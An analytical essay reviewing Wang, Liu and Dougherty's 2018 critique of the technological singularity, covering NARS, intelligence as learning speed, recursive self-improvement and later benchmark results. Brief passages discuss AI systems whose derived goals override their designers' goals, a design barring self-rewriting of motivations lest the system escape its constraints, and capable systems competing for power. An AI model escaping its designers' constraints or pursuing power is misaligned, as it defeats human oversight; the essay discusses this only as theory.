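# Pei Wang, Kai Liu and Quinn Dougherty's 2018 critique of the technological singularity

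## What the paper set out to answer

The technological singularity is a supposed future moment when artificial intelligence (AI) overtakes human intelligence and humans can no longer understand events. In the essay collection *AI and the Singularity*, Logan and Braga (2020) trace the word to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so rapid that human affairs could not continue as we know them. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the term, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted that the singularity will happen in 2045.

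Pei Wang, Kai Liu and Quinn Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, argue that people can build a computer system that works on the same principles as the human mind, and that doing so need not bring on a singularity. They call the singularity "an ill-conceived notion" because it rests on a wrong idea of intelligence. Belief in it, on their analysis, joins three presumptions:

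1. A single real number can measure the intelligence of a system.
2. AI can raise its own intelligence, either by learning or by recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the very abilities with which it makes its next improvements.
3. Once AI passes the human level, its entire future lies beyond human comprehension.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty criticize the full version of the singularity, not the looser one some writers use, which means only the day when computers reach or pass human intelligence. They argue that intelligence is a speed of learning and not a score, that its level probably stops not far above the human one, and that the people who design such a system will still understand in principle how it works.

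Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, conceived the article and drafted it after discussions with his co-authors. Liu, of the School of Psychology at Central China Normal University, and Dougherty, of the Philly AGI Team, revised the draft. Most of the ideas are Wang's, and he had held them for a long time. He wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 34 works in the reference list, and the authors say they present no new technical ideas.

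The article covers little of the debate about the singularity and AI risk. The authors cite Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* once. They also cite philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the prospect and dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, once. They cite no publication of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although Wang had held a published dialogue with it in 2012. They do not discuss whether AI might seize power from people.

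### The article it answers

The special issue in which the paper appeared partly explains these gaps. The journal *Information* opened the issue, on the singularity, in 2017. Its guest editors, Adriana Braga and Robert Logan, invited papers on both sides and described their own lead article as quite critical of the idea. Braga is a communication scholar in Rio de Janeiro, and Logan is a Toronto physicist who had worked with the media theorist Marshall McLuhan.

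In that lead article, *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017), Braga and Logan hold that no computer can ever match human intelligence. If so, the singularity is impossible, and so is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general-purpose AI, which they also call "strong AI". They argue that a computer is a device for logic, and that logic only shows that one set of statements is equivalent to another. It cannot supply a new assumption of the kind Einstein needed for relativity. Human intelligence, they say, also draws on purpose, curiosity, imagination, intuition, emotion, aesthetics, values, wisdom and humour, all of which presuppose a self, and a machine has none. For this point they draw on the scholar Terrence Deacon, who holds that information is always for somebody and toward some end. They also use McLuhan's contrast of figure and ground, treating logic as the figure and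 the rest of human experience as the ground that gives it meaning.

They also address what they consider the hardest case for their view. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which they mistakenly credit to OpenAI, taught itself the board game Go in three days and then won all 100 games against an earlier champion program. They answer that a game is a closed system with fixed rules, while life is an open system.

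Braga and Logan admit that they chose their list of attributes subjectively. They say they wrote because they feared enthusiasts would lower the standard for what counts as human intelligence until machines could meet it. Part of their case is therefore about what "intelligence" ought to mean, which an engineering result could not settle.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty agree that the listed features are all necessary for AGI and that the mainstream techniques of 2018 could not produce them, but they reject the claim that computers as such cannot. They also complain that the lead article's 68 references include nothing from the conferences or the journal of AGI research. They say they share Braga and Logan's conclusion about the singularity for completely different reasons, but the agreement is weaker than this suggests. Braga and Logan use "singularity" to mean that computers become more intelligent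 than their makers. Wang and his co-authors expect an AGI to surpass a human being in total problem-solving score, though not on every task. A reader who takes "intelligent" to mean a high score would count that as Braga and Logan's singularity.

### Three things people mean by "AI"

The authors think much of the disagreement comes from three different senses of the word "AI". To the general public, it means a computer system that behaves exactly like a human mind. The familiar form of this idea is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. The authors know of no AGI researcher with that goal, and they point out that Alan Turing offered his test as a sufficient sign of thinking, not a necessary one.

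Most researchers use "artificial intelligence" to mean a system that solves particular problems that only human minds could once solve. Nearly everything in the textbooks, including deep learning, fits this definition. Wang, Liu and Dougherty say the field retreated to it after early attempts to build general "thinking machines" failed.

AGI researchers, who adopted their own label around 2005 to set their work apart, want to build a computer system with the same cognitive functions as the human mind. Such a system need not behave like a person, because its behavior depends on its input as well as its mechanism, just as two very similar mathematical functions return different values for different arguments. A machine with a humanlike mechanism but without a human body or a human life will have different experiences, so it will form different beliefs and behave differently.

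Giving a machine human experience would require cameras that match the human eye in sensitivity, resolution and response time, which is far more than vision itself needs. Even perfect senses would provide only physical experience. For social experience, everyone would have to treat the machine as human, and many people would see no reason to. If everyone did, the result could properly be called "Artificial Human Intelligence", and a definition of intelligence based on it would exclude intelligent animals and extraterrestrials from the start.

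Braga and Logan mix these senses in the lead article when they discuss Watson, the IBM system that beat the champion of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. They object that Watson did not understand its own answers or celebrate its victory, and ask, "What kind of intelligence is that?" Watson's engineers set out to solve a particular problem and succeeded, whereas expecting Watson to celebrate means judging it by its resemblance to humans. Neither the success nor the missing celebration bears on whether a computer could have the general functions of a mind, because nobody designed Watson to have them. Two people could agree on every fact about Watson and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they use the word in different senses. According to Wang, Liu and Dougherty, Braga and Logan mix the senses throughout the article, judging AGI as if its aim were to replicate human behaviour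 and its present state were that of ordinary applied AI.

### Intelligence as adaptation

Wang's own definition of intelligence contrasts it with computation. A program that sorts a list has a suitable algorithm and enough time and memory to run it. Intelligence is needed when a system has no ready algorithm, or too little time or memory, and must adapt. It then uses past experience to predict a future that will differ from the past, and divides scarce resources among more demands than it can satisfy. Wang calls this condition the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR). He considers it a permanent constraint on any intelligent system, which better hardware would not remove.

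The definition bears directly on the Go example. Braga and Logan hold that computers succeed only inside closed systems. Wang also starts from the openness of the world, because AIKR requires a design to cope from the outset with problems for which nobody has supplied the rules. To address whether a machine can do this well, Wang, Liu and Dougherty turn to their own system.

### How NARS works

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is Wang's AGI project, open-source since 2008. Its memory is a network of concepts, and its beliefs are statements that link them. For example, "robin → bird" means roughly that a robin is a type of bird. Each statement has a truth-value, which measures how far the system's experience supports it. The system is called "non-axiomatic" because any statement about the world can be revised.

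A truth-value consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. *Frequency* is the share of positive evidence in all the evidence so far. *Confidence* is the share that the present evidence would make up of the total after a fixed further amount, *k*, had come in. With *w*⁺ pieces of positive evidence out of *w*:

frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*  confidence = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

If the system has four observations bearing on "birds can fly", three for and one against, and *k* is 1, then frequency is 3/4 = 0.75 and confidence is 4/5 = 0.8. With thirty observations for and ten against, frequency would still be 0.75, but confidence would rise to 40/41, or about 0.98. Confidence can never reach 1, so further evidence can always shift the belief. If a separate source supplies four more observations, only one of them positive, the system adds them to the first four, giving a frequency of 4/8 = 0.5 and a confidence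 of 8/9, or about 0.89. This frequency lies between those of the two conflicting sources, and the confidence is higher than either source gives alone.

New beliefs come from inference, usually from two statements that share a term. From "robins are birds" and "birds can fly", NARS deduces that robins can fly. It can also take "robins are birds" and "robins can fly" as some support for "birds can fly" (induction), and "robins can fly" and "birds can fly" as some support for "robins are birds" (abduction). Neither induction nor abduction is valid in classical logic, but in NARS each step contributes a single piece of evidence, which gives a confidence of at most 0.5 when *k* is 1. Repeated cases can add to that evidence.

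Users give NARS three kinds of task: judgments to absorb, questions to answer and goals to achieve. Since it cannot work through all of them, every concept, task and belief has a priority. NARS picks a concept at random, with higher-priority concepts more likely to be chosen but lower-priority ones still possible, and then picks a task and a belief within that concept in the same way. It carries out one step of inference on the pair, adjusts their priorities according to how useful the step was, stores or reports the results and begins again.

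Each step NARS takes changes its memory, which carries over from one problem to the next, so it may take a different route when asked the same question again. Wang, Liu and Dougherty use this to dispute the lead article's claim that computers only do what their programmers ask and are therefore extensions of their programmers' minds. Two copies of NARS with the same design end up with different concepts, beliefs and skills if they have different histories, which the designer did not choose.

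### The features that computers supposedly lack

The authors then match the items on Braga and Logan's list to parts of this machinery. The *self* is a concept in the system's memory like any other, except that it has built-in links to the operations the system can perform. At first it covers what the system can do and sense, and experience adds the system's relations to other things.

For *emotion*, NARS compares the current situation with its goals. The more closely they match, the higher its satisfaction on that point, and a running total across recent tasks serves as its general mood. NARS gives more processing to events with a strong emotional value, good or bad, and more resources to new tasks when it is in a positive state.

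*Autonomy* comes from the way NARS forms goals. Its original goals all come from designers or users, but it derives further goals from them based on its beliefs, and a derived goal can become stronger than its parent goal and even suppress it. The authors also trace originality and creativity to this process, and acknowledge that it makes the system harder to keep in line with human interests. They account for other items too, such as intuition, which they explain as a belief whose origins are too complicated or vague for the system to recall.

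Wang, Liu and Dougherty had not yet addressed imagination, aesthetics or humour in NARS. They accept that these are also necessary for AGI, so by their own standard NARS fell short of AGI in 2018. They claim only preliminary forms of the other capacities. The article describes mechanisms but reports no experiment, so readers must judge from the design whether "emotion" is the right name for a satisfaction score.

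Wang, Liu and Dougherty expect critics to call such features "fake". They grant that emotions in NARS will never be identical to human ones and will lack the bodily processes of human emotion. But people say that fish and birds have vision, although what these animals see differs greatly from what humans see. In the same way, "emotion" can name a function that humans and machines perform differently. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from difference alone. It is a weaker reply to Braga and Logan, who object that nobody is there to have the emotion. The self-concept in NARS answers that objection only if a functional description can capture a self, which is what the two sides dispute. Wang, Liu and Dougherty themselves call the definition of these features "highly controversial".

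### Replies and later uses

The guest editors did not answer the challenge. In their overview of the special issue, *AI and the Singularity: A Fallacy or a Great Opportunity?* (2019), Braga and Logan repeat their list of uniquely human attributes and discuss none of the contributions except their own. They write that no conclusion is possible while AI is in its infancy, but they also conclude that AI by itself "will never entirely replace human intelligence".

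Their evidence is an episode from astronomy. Automated software at one gravitational-wave detector threw out a signal from two merging neutron stars because of a glitch, and a scientist, Reed Essick, recovered it by going through the data himself. The episode is a good reason to be wary of trusting that software, but it is a weak argument against Wang, who also thinks that special-purpose programs lack general intelligence. One program's failure also cannot support a claim about what will "never" happen.

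In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limitations of Information* (2018), Paul Walton, another contributor, cites the paper's argument that human experience would be hard to give to a machine. He draws a more worrying conclusion from it, that an AGI with different experiences will have a different viewpoint and behave differently, and that letting it learn from its mistakes on the job is hard to accept where the risks are high. Walton also quotes a sentence from the paper on the limits of machine learning, but attributes it to the textbook author Peter Flach, whom Wang and his colleagues had cited in support.

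In *Technological Singularity* (2018), Alexey Potapov separates the singularity from AI. He defines it as a series of ever faster jumps in the complexity of evolving systems, with human culture as the likely basis of the next one, and he holds that this idea would remain valid even if AGI proved impossible. The three presumptions do not describe this kind of singularity, so Wang, Liu and Dougherty's critique does not apply to it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018), by Roman Yampolskiy, defends the possibility of runaway self-improvement in AI, but it responds to the computer scientist Toby Walsh and does not refer to Wang. MIRI and its associates appear not to have published a reply to Wang, Liu and Dougherty's paper.

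## Is intelligence problem-solving ability or speed of learning?

Predicting a singularity requires some quantity that rises past the human level. In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty say that such a quantity would be hard to define for a general-purpose system, but they assume for the sake of argument that someone has defined it. They call it S(t), a system's total problem-solving score at time t. They object that S(t) leaves out time. They argue that people usually associate intelligence more with what a system has learned to do than with what it could do from the start. They therefore measure intelligence by S′(t), the rate at which the score is rising at time t. If S(t) were the distance a car has covered, S′(t) would be its speed.

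S′(t) is also a real number, so Wang and his co-authors' view is consistent with the first presumption as they worded it. They disagree with believers in the singularity about which number measures intelligence, and acknowledge that most AI researchers would not choose S′(t).

### Four types of system

Wang, Liu and Dougherty sort systems by the shape of the curve S(t):

- In a B-type system the score never changes, so S′(t) is zero. All traditional computer programs belong here, including some that people call AI.
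- In a P-type system the score climbs towards a limit, and S′(t) shrinks towards zero. The authors put most machine-learning algorithms here.
- In a G-type system the score rises without limit at a constant rate. They put many AGI projects here, including Wang's own system, NARS.
- In an R-type system both S(t) and S′(t) grow exponentially. They do not believe anyone can build one.

This example uses invented numbers, not figures from the paper, to show how far the two measures can diverge. The four scores are B = 100, P = 80(1 − 2⁻ᵗ), G = 10t and R = 2ᵗ.

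| Type | Score at t = 1 | Rate at t = 1 | Score at t = 4 | Rate at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| P | 40 | 27.7 | 75 | 3.5 |
| G | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| R | 2 | 1.4 | 16 | 11.1 |

At t = 4 the ranking by rate is the reverse of the ranking by score. Wang, Liu and Dougherty point out that any of the four types can have the highest score, depending on the constants and when the score is measured, whereas the order by learning is "basically" B, P, G, R. That order describes the long run, and in this example it holds only from about t = 3.9. At t = 1 the P-type system learns fastest by a wide margin and the R-type hardly learns at all.

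The choice of units also matters. Suppose an examiner reported the logarithm of each score, as seismologists do with the size of earthquakes. The R-type curve would become a straight line, characteristic of a G-type system, although the system itself had not changed. At t = 1 the G-type system would now be the fastest learner, ahead of the P-type. Taking logarithms preserves the ranking of scores but can change which system is improving faster. Since Wang, Liu and Dougherty leave S undefined, the boundary between steady and exponential growth depends on the choice of units, and much of their case against the singularity rests on that boundary.

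### Calculators, experts and language models

A pocket calculator does arithmetic far better than any person but never improves, so its S′(t) is zero. Wang, Liu and Dougherty intend this result. They say that if high performance were enough to count as intelligent, calculators and sorting algorithms would qualify in their domains, and people would need another word, such as "AGI", for systems that learn.

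The definition works less well for a surgeon at the top of her field who has learned nothing new for a year. Her S′(t) is also zero, which puts her level with the calculator and below her own students. Unlike the calculator, she could learn if she had to, but defending the definition that way replaces an actual rate with a capacity. Wang, Liu and Dougherty define S′(t) as the rate at a given moment, yet they also call it "learning capability". For G-type systems, they reserve the word "intelligence" for the meta level, meaning the mostly built-in mechanism by which a system learns, and assign beliefs and skills to the object level. If intelligence is the mechanism, the surgeon keeps hers, and S′(t) is only an unreliable sign of it, because a better teacher or more memory can speed up learning while the mechanism stays the same.

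With a language model, it is unclear what counts as the system. Its developers train it by adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, and they usually freeze the weights before the public uses it. In the paper's classification, the training looks P-type and the frozen model B-type. Yet a frozen model can pick up the rules of a new game from its input, or keep notes, and its score may rise until someone deletes them. Its developers also release a successor that starts from a higher score. S′(t) is zero for the weights alone, can be positive for the weights together with the notes, and is positive for the developers' series of models. Wang and his co-authors would probably exclude the series, because when they discuss exponential growth they ask for evidence about a single system that improves itself. But a reader who wants to know what AI will be able to do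 in ten years has good reason to consider the whole series.

### The appeal to IQ

Wang, Liu and Dougherty argue that the intelligence quotient (IQ) fits their view of intelligence as speed of learning, even though IQ tests score the problems a person can solve. They point out that IQ is a person's mental age divided by chronological age, multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old has an IQ of 10/8 × 100 = 125. Human beings start life with roughly similar abilities, so a child who is ahead at eight must have learned faster. They add that this reasoning fails for machines, which can start with very different abilities.

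Even for children, the quotient reflects the average speed of learning since birth, whereas S′(t) is the speed now. A child who learned quickly until the age of seven and then stopped would still have a high quotient at eight. Modern tests have also dropped the quotient, which makes little sense for adults because a forty-year-old who solved the same problems as at twenty would have lost half his IQ. Testers now compare each person with others of the same age and usually set the average at 100. Part of the paper's argument still holds, because among people of one age who started out equal, the higher scorer has learned faster on average, but the score does not measure how fast an adult is learning now.

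### Measuring the rate

Wang, Liu and Dougherty classify NARS as G-type based on its design. They give no scores for it over time, so it is unclear whether its score would rise steadily or level off. Wang's own assumption of limited resources, AIKR, is a reason to expect it to level off. A system with finite memory must eventually discard some beliefs to make room for others, so its score probably could not rise forever on the same hardware. Engineers could keep adding memory, but learning would then explain only part of the growth.

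Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, sketched a test that would produce the missing curve. A program would generate artificial worlds with their own laws of cause and effect, some of which would change over time. An agent would have to bring the objects in a world from one state to another, and would score higher for using fewer observations and less time. The testers could adjust the score for the memory and computation the agent used, and then calculate the score's rate of change. The worlds have to be new to avoid what Xu and Ren call "the trap of developers' experience". Once developers have seen a problem, they can build their own solution into the agent, so the test measures their ability instead of the agent's.

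Xu and Ren take their idea of adaptation largely from Wang, but they would combine how fast an agent adapts with how well it performs in the end and how well it copes when the laws change. This deals sensibly with the surgeon, who could show her intelligence by mastering an unfamiliar operation. Xu and Ren left building the test to later work.

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) also separates the ability to learn from performance on tasks. It divides the ability to learn into three dimensions, one of which is learning from an instructor's explicit guidance. This supports Wang's distinction between learning and performing, but also suggests that speed of learning may be several quantities.

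### The objection from the Singularity Institute

Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, had already challenged Wang's definition in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). With his colleague Anna Salamon, Muehlhauser defined intelligence as an agent's capacity to use resources efficiently to shape the world according to its preferences. He was content for Wang to call this capacity "instrumental rationality" instead. He argued that a system that is very good at achieving its goals can threaten people, whatever the ability is called.

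Wang replied that the definition was too broad to support useful conclusions. It covers both NARS and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer can run. Wang does not count AIXI as intelligent because it does not work under AIKR, and he held that most of the Institute's conclusions were about systems like AIXI. His objection is sound as a warning about proofs, since a theorem about an agent with unlimited computing power may fail for one that has to guess and forget.

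This argument is less effective against Muehlhauser's definition, because using resources efficiently matters most when they are scarce. Muehlhauser replied that his definition also covers systems working under AIKR, and asked whether humans are close to a natural ceiling on the ability to achieve goals. In his next message, Wang turned to goals and safety without answering the question.

The 2018 paper gives a partial answer, since Wang, Liu and Dougherty set no upper limit on the S(t) of a G-type system. They therefore accept most of what worried Muehlhauser but call it something other than intelligence. However, Muehlhauser and Salamon meant machines that at least match people in virtually all domains of interest, whereas Wang and his co-authors expect AGI to still lose to people at some tasks. The steady growth they expect would also give people more time to respond than exponential growth.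 Both are predictions about what machines will do, and redefining intelligence does not make either more likely.

### Efficiency, and the case against any scale

The AI researcher François Chollet offered a definition close to Wang's in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than skill itself. But Wang measures improvement per unit of time, while Chollet accounts for how much prior knowledge and experience a system needed. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a game in one day, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. Their scores have risen equally fast, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure. Added hardware can let a program play more games in a day without learning more from each, which can raise its speed of learning without raising its intelligence in Chollet's sense.

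Xu and Ren describe the scale of generalisation that goes with this definition. A sorting algorithm, which cannot handle any uncertainty, is at the bottom. Machine-learning systems that handle tasks their developers have defined rank above it, followed by systems that cope with surprises across a broad family of tasks. Chollet uses the word "intelligence" only for systems that can deal with unforeseen problems across an unknown range of tasks.

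Philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject every such scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any weighting of them would be arbitrary. One method might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different figure. AI makes the problem worse because it combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. Language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows human-level general intelligence. At best, they say, such tests correlate with wider abilities within one species.

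Their objection applies to S′(t) as much as to S(t). Suppose one system gains 10 points a month at chess and none at translation, while another gains 2 and 6. If the two skills count equally, the first system averages 5 points a month and the second 4. If translation counts three times as much as chess, the first averages 2.5 and the second 5. The same system comes out ahead under every weighting only if it learns every skill at least as fast as the other.

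Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless there is a single quantity to plot against time. This objection undercuts the first presumption more thoroughly than Wang's does. It does not guarantee safety, since a system could do great harm with a handful of abilities and no meaningful overall score. They also warn that people with too narrow an idea of intelligence might fail to notice a highly intelligent system that thinks in unfamiliar ways.

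### The forecast about mainstream AI

In 2018 Wang, Liu and Dougherty predicted that mainstream AI "will not naturally grow" into AGI, because its developers aim at problem-solving ability. They argued that a specialised technique does not become general by getting stronger, and that engineers cannot make a general system by bundling specialised ones. Ben Goertzel, a founder of the AGI research community, similarly argued in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that improving language models step by step was not a practical route to human-level AGI. He called them "closed-scope" systems, confined to the kinds of task that people had illustrated on the Internet.

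ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is directly relevant to these forecasts. It puts an AI agent into interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal, so the agent must discover both by acting (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts it with two earlier versions that measured "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3 comes much closer to testing S′(t) than an ordinary examination does.

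When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on that setup in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Using an adapted setup, it also became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported.

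The setup is the software that connects a model to the test, and the standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, 37 points more than with ARC Prize's. Some of the ability to adapt therefore comes from the software around the model, which is another reason to be clear about what counts as the system. The rise from under 1% to 70.3% is still very large.

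ARC Prize also examined how GPT-6 Astra worked, in posts quoted in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each environment, including details such as the lengths of mechanisms and what each control did. It outperformed people on 96% of the levels. It used a short experience of an environment to predict what would happen next, which is close to what Wang means by adaptation.

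On this evidence, the 2018 forecast has done badly. Systems that grew out of mainstream deep learning can now learn how an environment works without being given a description of it. Wang could reply that a short test cannot show whether a curve will soon flatten or keep rising for years, as a G-type curve must. He could also say that developers have added new techniques, which the paper said AGI would need. But a forecast that allows for any new technique is very hard to refute, because every later system contains something that earlier ones lacked. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, sees Astra's symbolic descriptions as support for his view that AI needs explicit models of the world. He does not regard the result as proof of AGI, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

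### Wang's view of language models

In *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, written soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Wang argues that a language model summarises how people use words, and so summarises their solutions to problems without solving the problems itself. He expected it to be of little use for problems beyond the current human consensus. An intelligent system, by contrast, would use language for its own purposes and speak from its own point of view.

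Wang concluded that ChatGPT was imitating reasoners, mainly because it reasoned well on some subjects and became confused on others. It often did better on subjects with more training data, whereas logic depends only on the form of an argument. But people also reason better about familiar subjects, so uneven reasoning is not enough to show imitation. ARC-AGI-3 is further evidence against him, since a model cannot get through an unknown environment by repeating what people have written about it.

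Wang also repeats in the essay that humanlike speech can be a sufficient sign of intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a Turing test in which people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged humans to be human. If humanlike speech is sufficient, that model was intelligent. Wang warns that people readily credit a fluent program with abilities it lacks. That may well be true, but if so, humanlike speech is not a sufficient sign of intelligence.

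Some prominent figures in deep learning share Wang's doubts about the current approach. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that larger language models alone will not reach human-level AI. Wang does not dismiss language models. In 2023, he suggested that NARS could use one as a source of knowledge and a conversational interface, without fully trusting it. In Owl Byte's *Exploring Artificial General Intelligence with Professor Pei Wang* (2025), a Temple University podcast, he discussed how NARS and deep learning could complement each other. In the abstract of a talk, he still presents NARS as a "fundamentally different vision of AGI" from the one that language models imply.

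Wang also does not think that a test result could settle whether AGI exists. In his online overview *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007, last updated in February 2026), he calls claims that someone has achieved AGI "only personal opinions", because researchers do not agree on a measure. He writes that those who favour language models usually take "general" to mean able to solve every problem that humans can solve, while for systems like NARS it means able to try any problem the system can represent, with no guarantee of success. No score on ARC-AGI-3 could show that a system is general in the second sense.

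## Can a system raise its own intelligence without limit?

According to the second presumption, AI can keep raising its own intelligence, either by learning or by recursive self-improvement. Wang, Liu and Dougherty accept that a system can keep learning for as long as it runs. They are much more doubtful that it can keep improving its learning mechanism.

### The object level and the meta level

*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* distinguishes a system's object level (its beliefs and skills) from its meta level (the mostly built-in mechanism by which it acquires them). In NARS, the belief that robins can fly is at the object level, while the formula that turns evidence into a confidence value is at the meta level. Wang and his co-authors call a system "human-level" if its meta level resembles that of the human mind, regardless of how much it knows, so a newly started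 AGI with no experience could qualify.

Learning at the object level changes what a system can do but not how it learns. For self-improvement to continue without limit, a system would have to improve how it learns, at the meta level, then use the better mechanism to improve that level again. Wang, Liu and Dougherty accept that a system can learn at the meta level, but they make four remarks about the difficulties.

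Wang, Liu and Dougherty point out that the boundary between the meta level and the object level depends on the system's design. One program might have a fixed rule for how long to practise each skill, while another learns this from experience. If both end up practising less, an engineer has changed the first program's meta level, but the second has only acquired a new belief. This weakens their later claim that the meta level has a ceiling. A designer could build a small fixed core and let the system learn most of its learning methods, which would move those methods to the object level, where Wang and his colleagues set no ceiling.

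Some proposals for self-improvement amount to trying out many designs and keeping the best. Wang, Liu and Dougherty consider this usually unrealistic because of the time, memory and risk involved. They also deny that a program that rewrites its own source code is thereby improving itself recursively. Programs in Lisp and Prolog have been able to generate and modify code for many years, with no fundamental effect, since a program in another language can do the same by changing its data. They are right, but changes to data can be just as far-reaching as changes to code. A language model's weights are data, and almost everything the model can do depends on them.

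Finally, they argue that existing machine-learning techniques suit only the object level. People have the same limitation, because their mental mechanisms are mostly innate and can be adjusted only slowly. The human species did "learn" its mechanism through evolution, but far more slowly, and a bad change usually kills the individual that carries it. This comparison works less well for software, because engineers can test a change in a copy and delete the copy if it fails. A bad change then wastes computing time but leaves the original system intact.

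Some researchers who share Wang's definition of intelligence are more hopeful about self-improvement. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) adopt AIKR and describe AERA, a design for autonomous control systems. An AERA system starts from a small "seed" of code written by its designers, then adds and discards components as it gathers experience. A prototype learned by observing people to hold live dialogues with them. The system is bounded by the mission its designers give it, by its limited knowledge and resources, and by parts that it may never rewrite. These include the parts that manage its motivations, because a system that could rewrite them might escape its designers' constraints. None of these bounds sets a maximum level of intelligence. Researchers can therefore accept AIKR and still aim for recursive self-improvement, though a prototype that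 learned one task is weak evidence of how far such improvement can go.

### The argument against an R-type system

Wang, Liu and Dougherty's case against the singularity has three premises:

1. A singularity in the full sense requires an R-type system, whose score and rate of learning both grow exponentially.
2. There is no convincing evidence that such a system is possible.
3. The level of intelligence probably has an upper bound "not much higher than the human-level".

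Wang, Liu and Dougherty conclude that an R-type system cannot exist, and therefore that a singularity will not happen. The first premise rests on their view that people would still understand a G-type system in principle, because its designers specify its meta level.

In support of the second premise, Wang, Liu and Dougherty object that believers' examples of exponential growth never concern a single system that improves itself. Moore's law, for instance, describes the progress of an industry, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is a fair criticism of the examples, but a lack of evidence counts against something only if evidence would probably have turned up by now. Wang and his coauthors themselves said that AGI research was still far from its goal in 2018, so nobody would have seen a self-improving AGI by then, whether or not one was possible.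 The premise justifies suspending judgment about R-type systems, but not concluding that they cannot exist.

The authors call the third premise "our hypothesis". They argue that people infer the possibility of superintelligence from the existence of minds below the human level, confusing gains in knowledge with gains in mechanism. In their view, a mind above the human level would need a completely different way of thinking that served adaptation better. They cannot rule this out, but they have seen no solid evidence for it, and they have no direct evidence for the ceiling either.

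Wang, Liu and Dougherty compare the measure of intelligence to the membership function of a fuzzy concept, which rates how well a vague term applies to something on a scale from 0 to 1. A man 1.75 metres tall might be "tall" to degree 0.5, and a man of 2 metres to degree 1. A man of 2.2 metres is taller still but cannot score above 1, so a score can have an upper limit even when the quantity it is based on has none.

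The AI theorist Marcus Hutter examines this problem of scale in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). If a perfect chess player has an intelligence, *I*, of 1, programs that get ever closer to perfect play never score above 1, so their intelligence doesn't explode. Converting the scores to 1/(1 − *I*) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, on a scale with no upper end. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess. But he adds that among highly capable competitors, a tiny lead on a bounded scale might decide which survives or holds power.

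Hutter's preferred measure of intelligence, an agent's average expected performance across all environments, also has a maximum. He therefore agrees with Wang that intelligence may have a ceiling. He knows of no good argument that humans are near it and doubts that they are, but he cannot rule it out. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to a limit, but little reason to think any limit is far above it.

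Muehlhauser and Wang ended their 2012 dialogue without answering Muehlhauser's question of whether humans are near a ceiling on achieving goals. The 2018 hypothesis does not settle the question, because it limits only the mechanism of adaptation, and how well a system achieves its goals also depends on its knowledge, equipment and speed.

### Growth that the four types leave out

Even if R-type systems are impossible, a system's rate of learning could still rise forever. Take a system with S(t) = t², whose rate of learning is S′(t) = 2t. It is neither G-type, because its rate of learning is not constant, nor R-type, because its growth is not exponential. Suppose a person gains 10 points a year. The system is gaining 2 points a year at the end of its first year, 10 at the end of its fifth and 20 at the end of its tenth. The paper measures intelligence by rate of learning, so the system's intelligence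 passes the human level after five years and keeps rising. The argument against R-type systems does not apply to it.

Such a singularity would be slow. The system would need another 495 years to learn a hundred times as fast as a person, while one whose rate doubled every year would need less than seven. The example still shows that Wang, Liu and Dougherty need their ceiling to get from "no exponential growth" to "no unlimited growth in intelligence".

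Their treatment of hardware creates a further difficulty. They say that more computing resources can obviously raise S(t), but in many cases those resources should raise S′(t) as well. NARS carries out one step of inference per cycle, so a computer twice as fast could run it for twice as many cycles a day. If new experience arrived quickly enough to make use of the extra cycles, NARS should learn faster with the same rules. With enough hardware, its S′(t) could pass the human level without any new mechanism.

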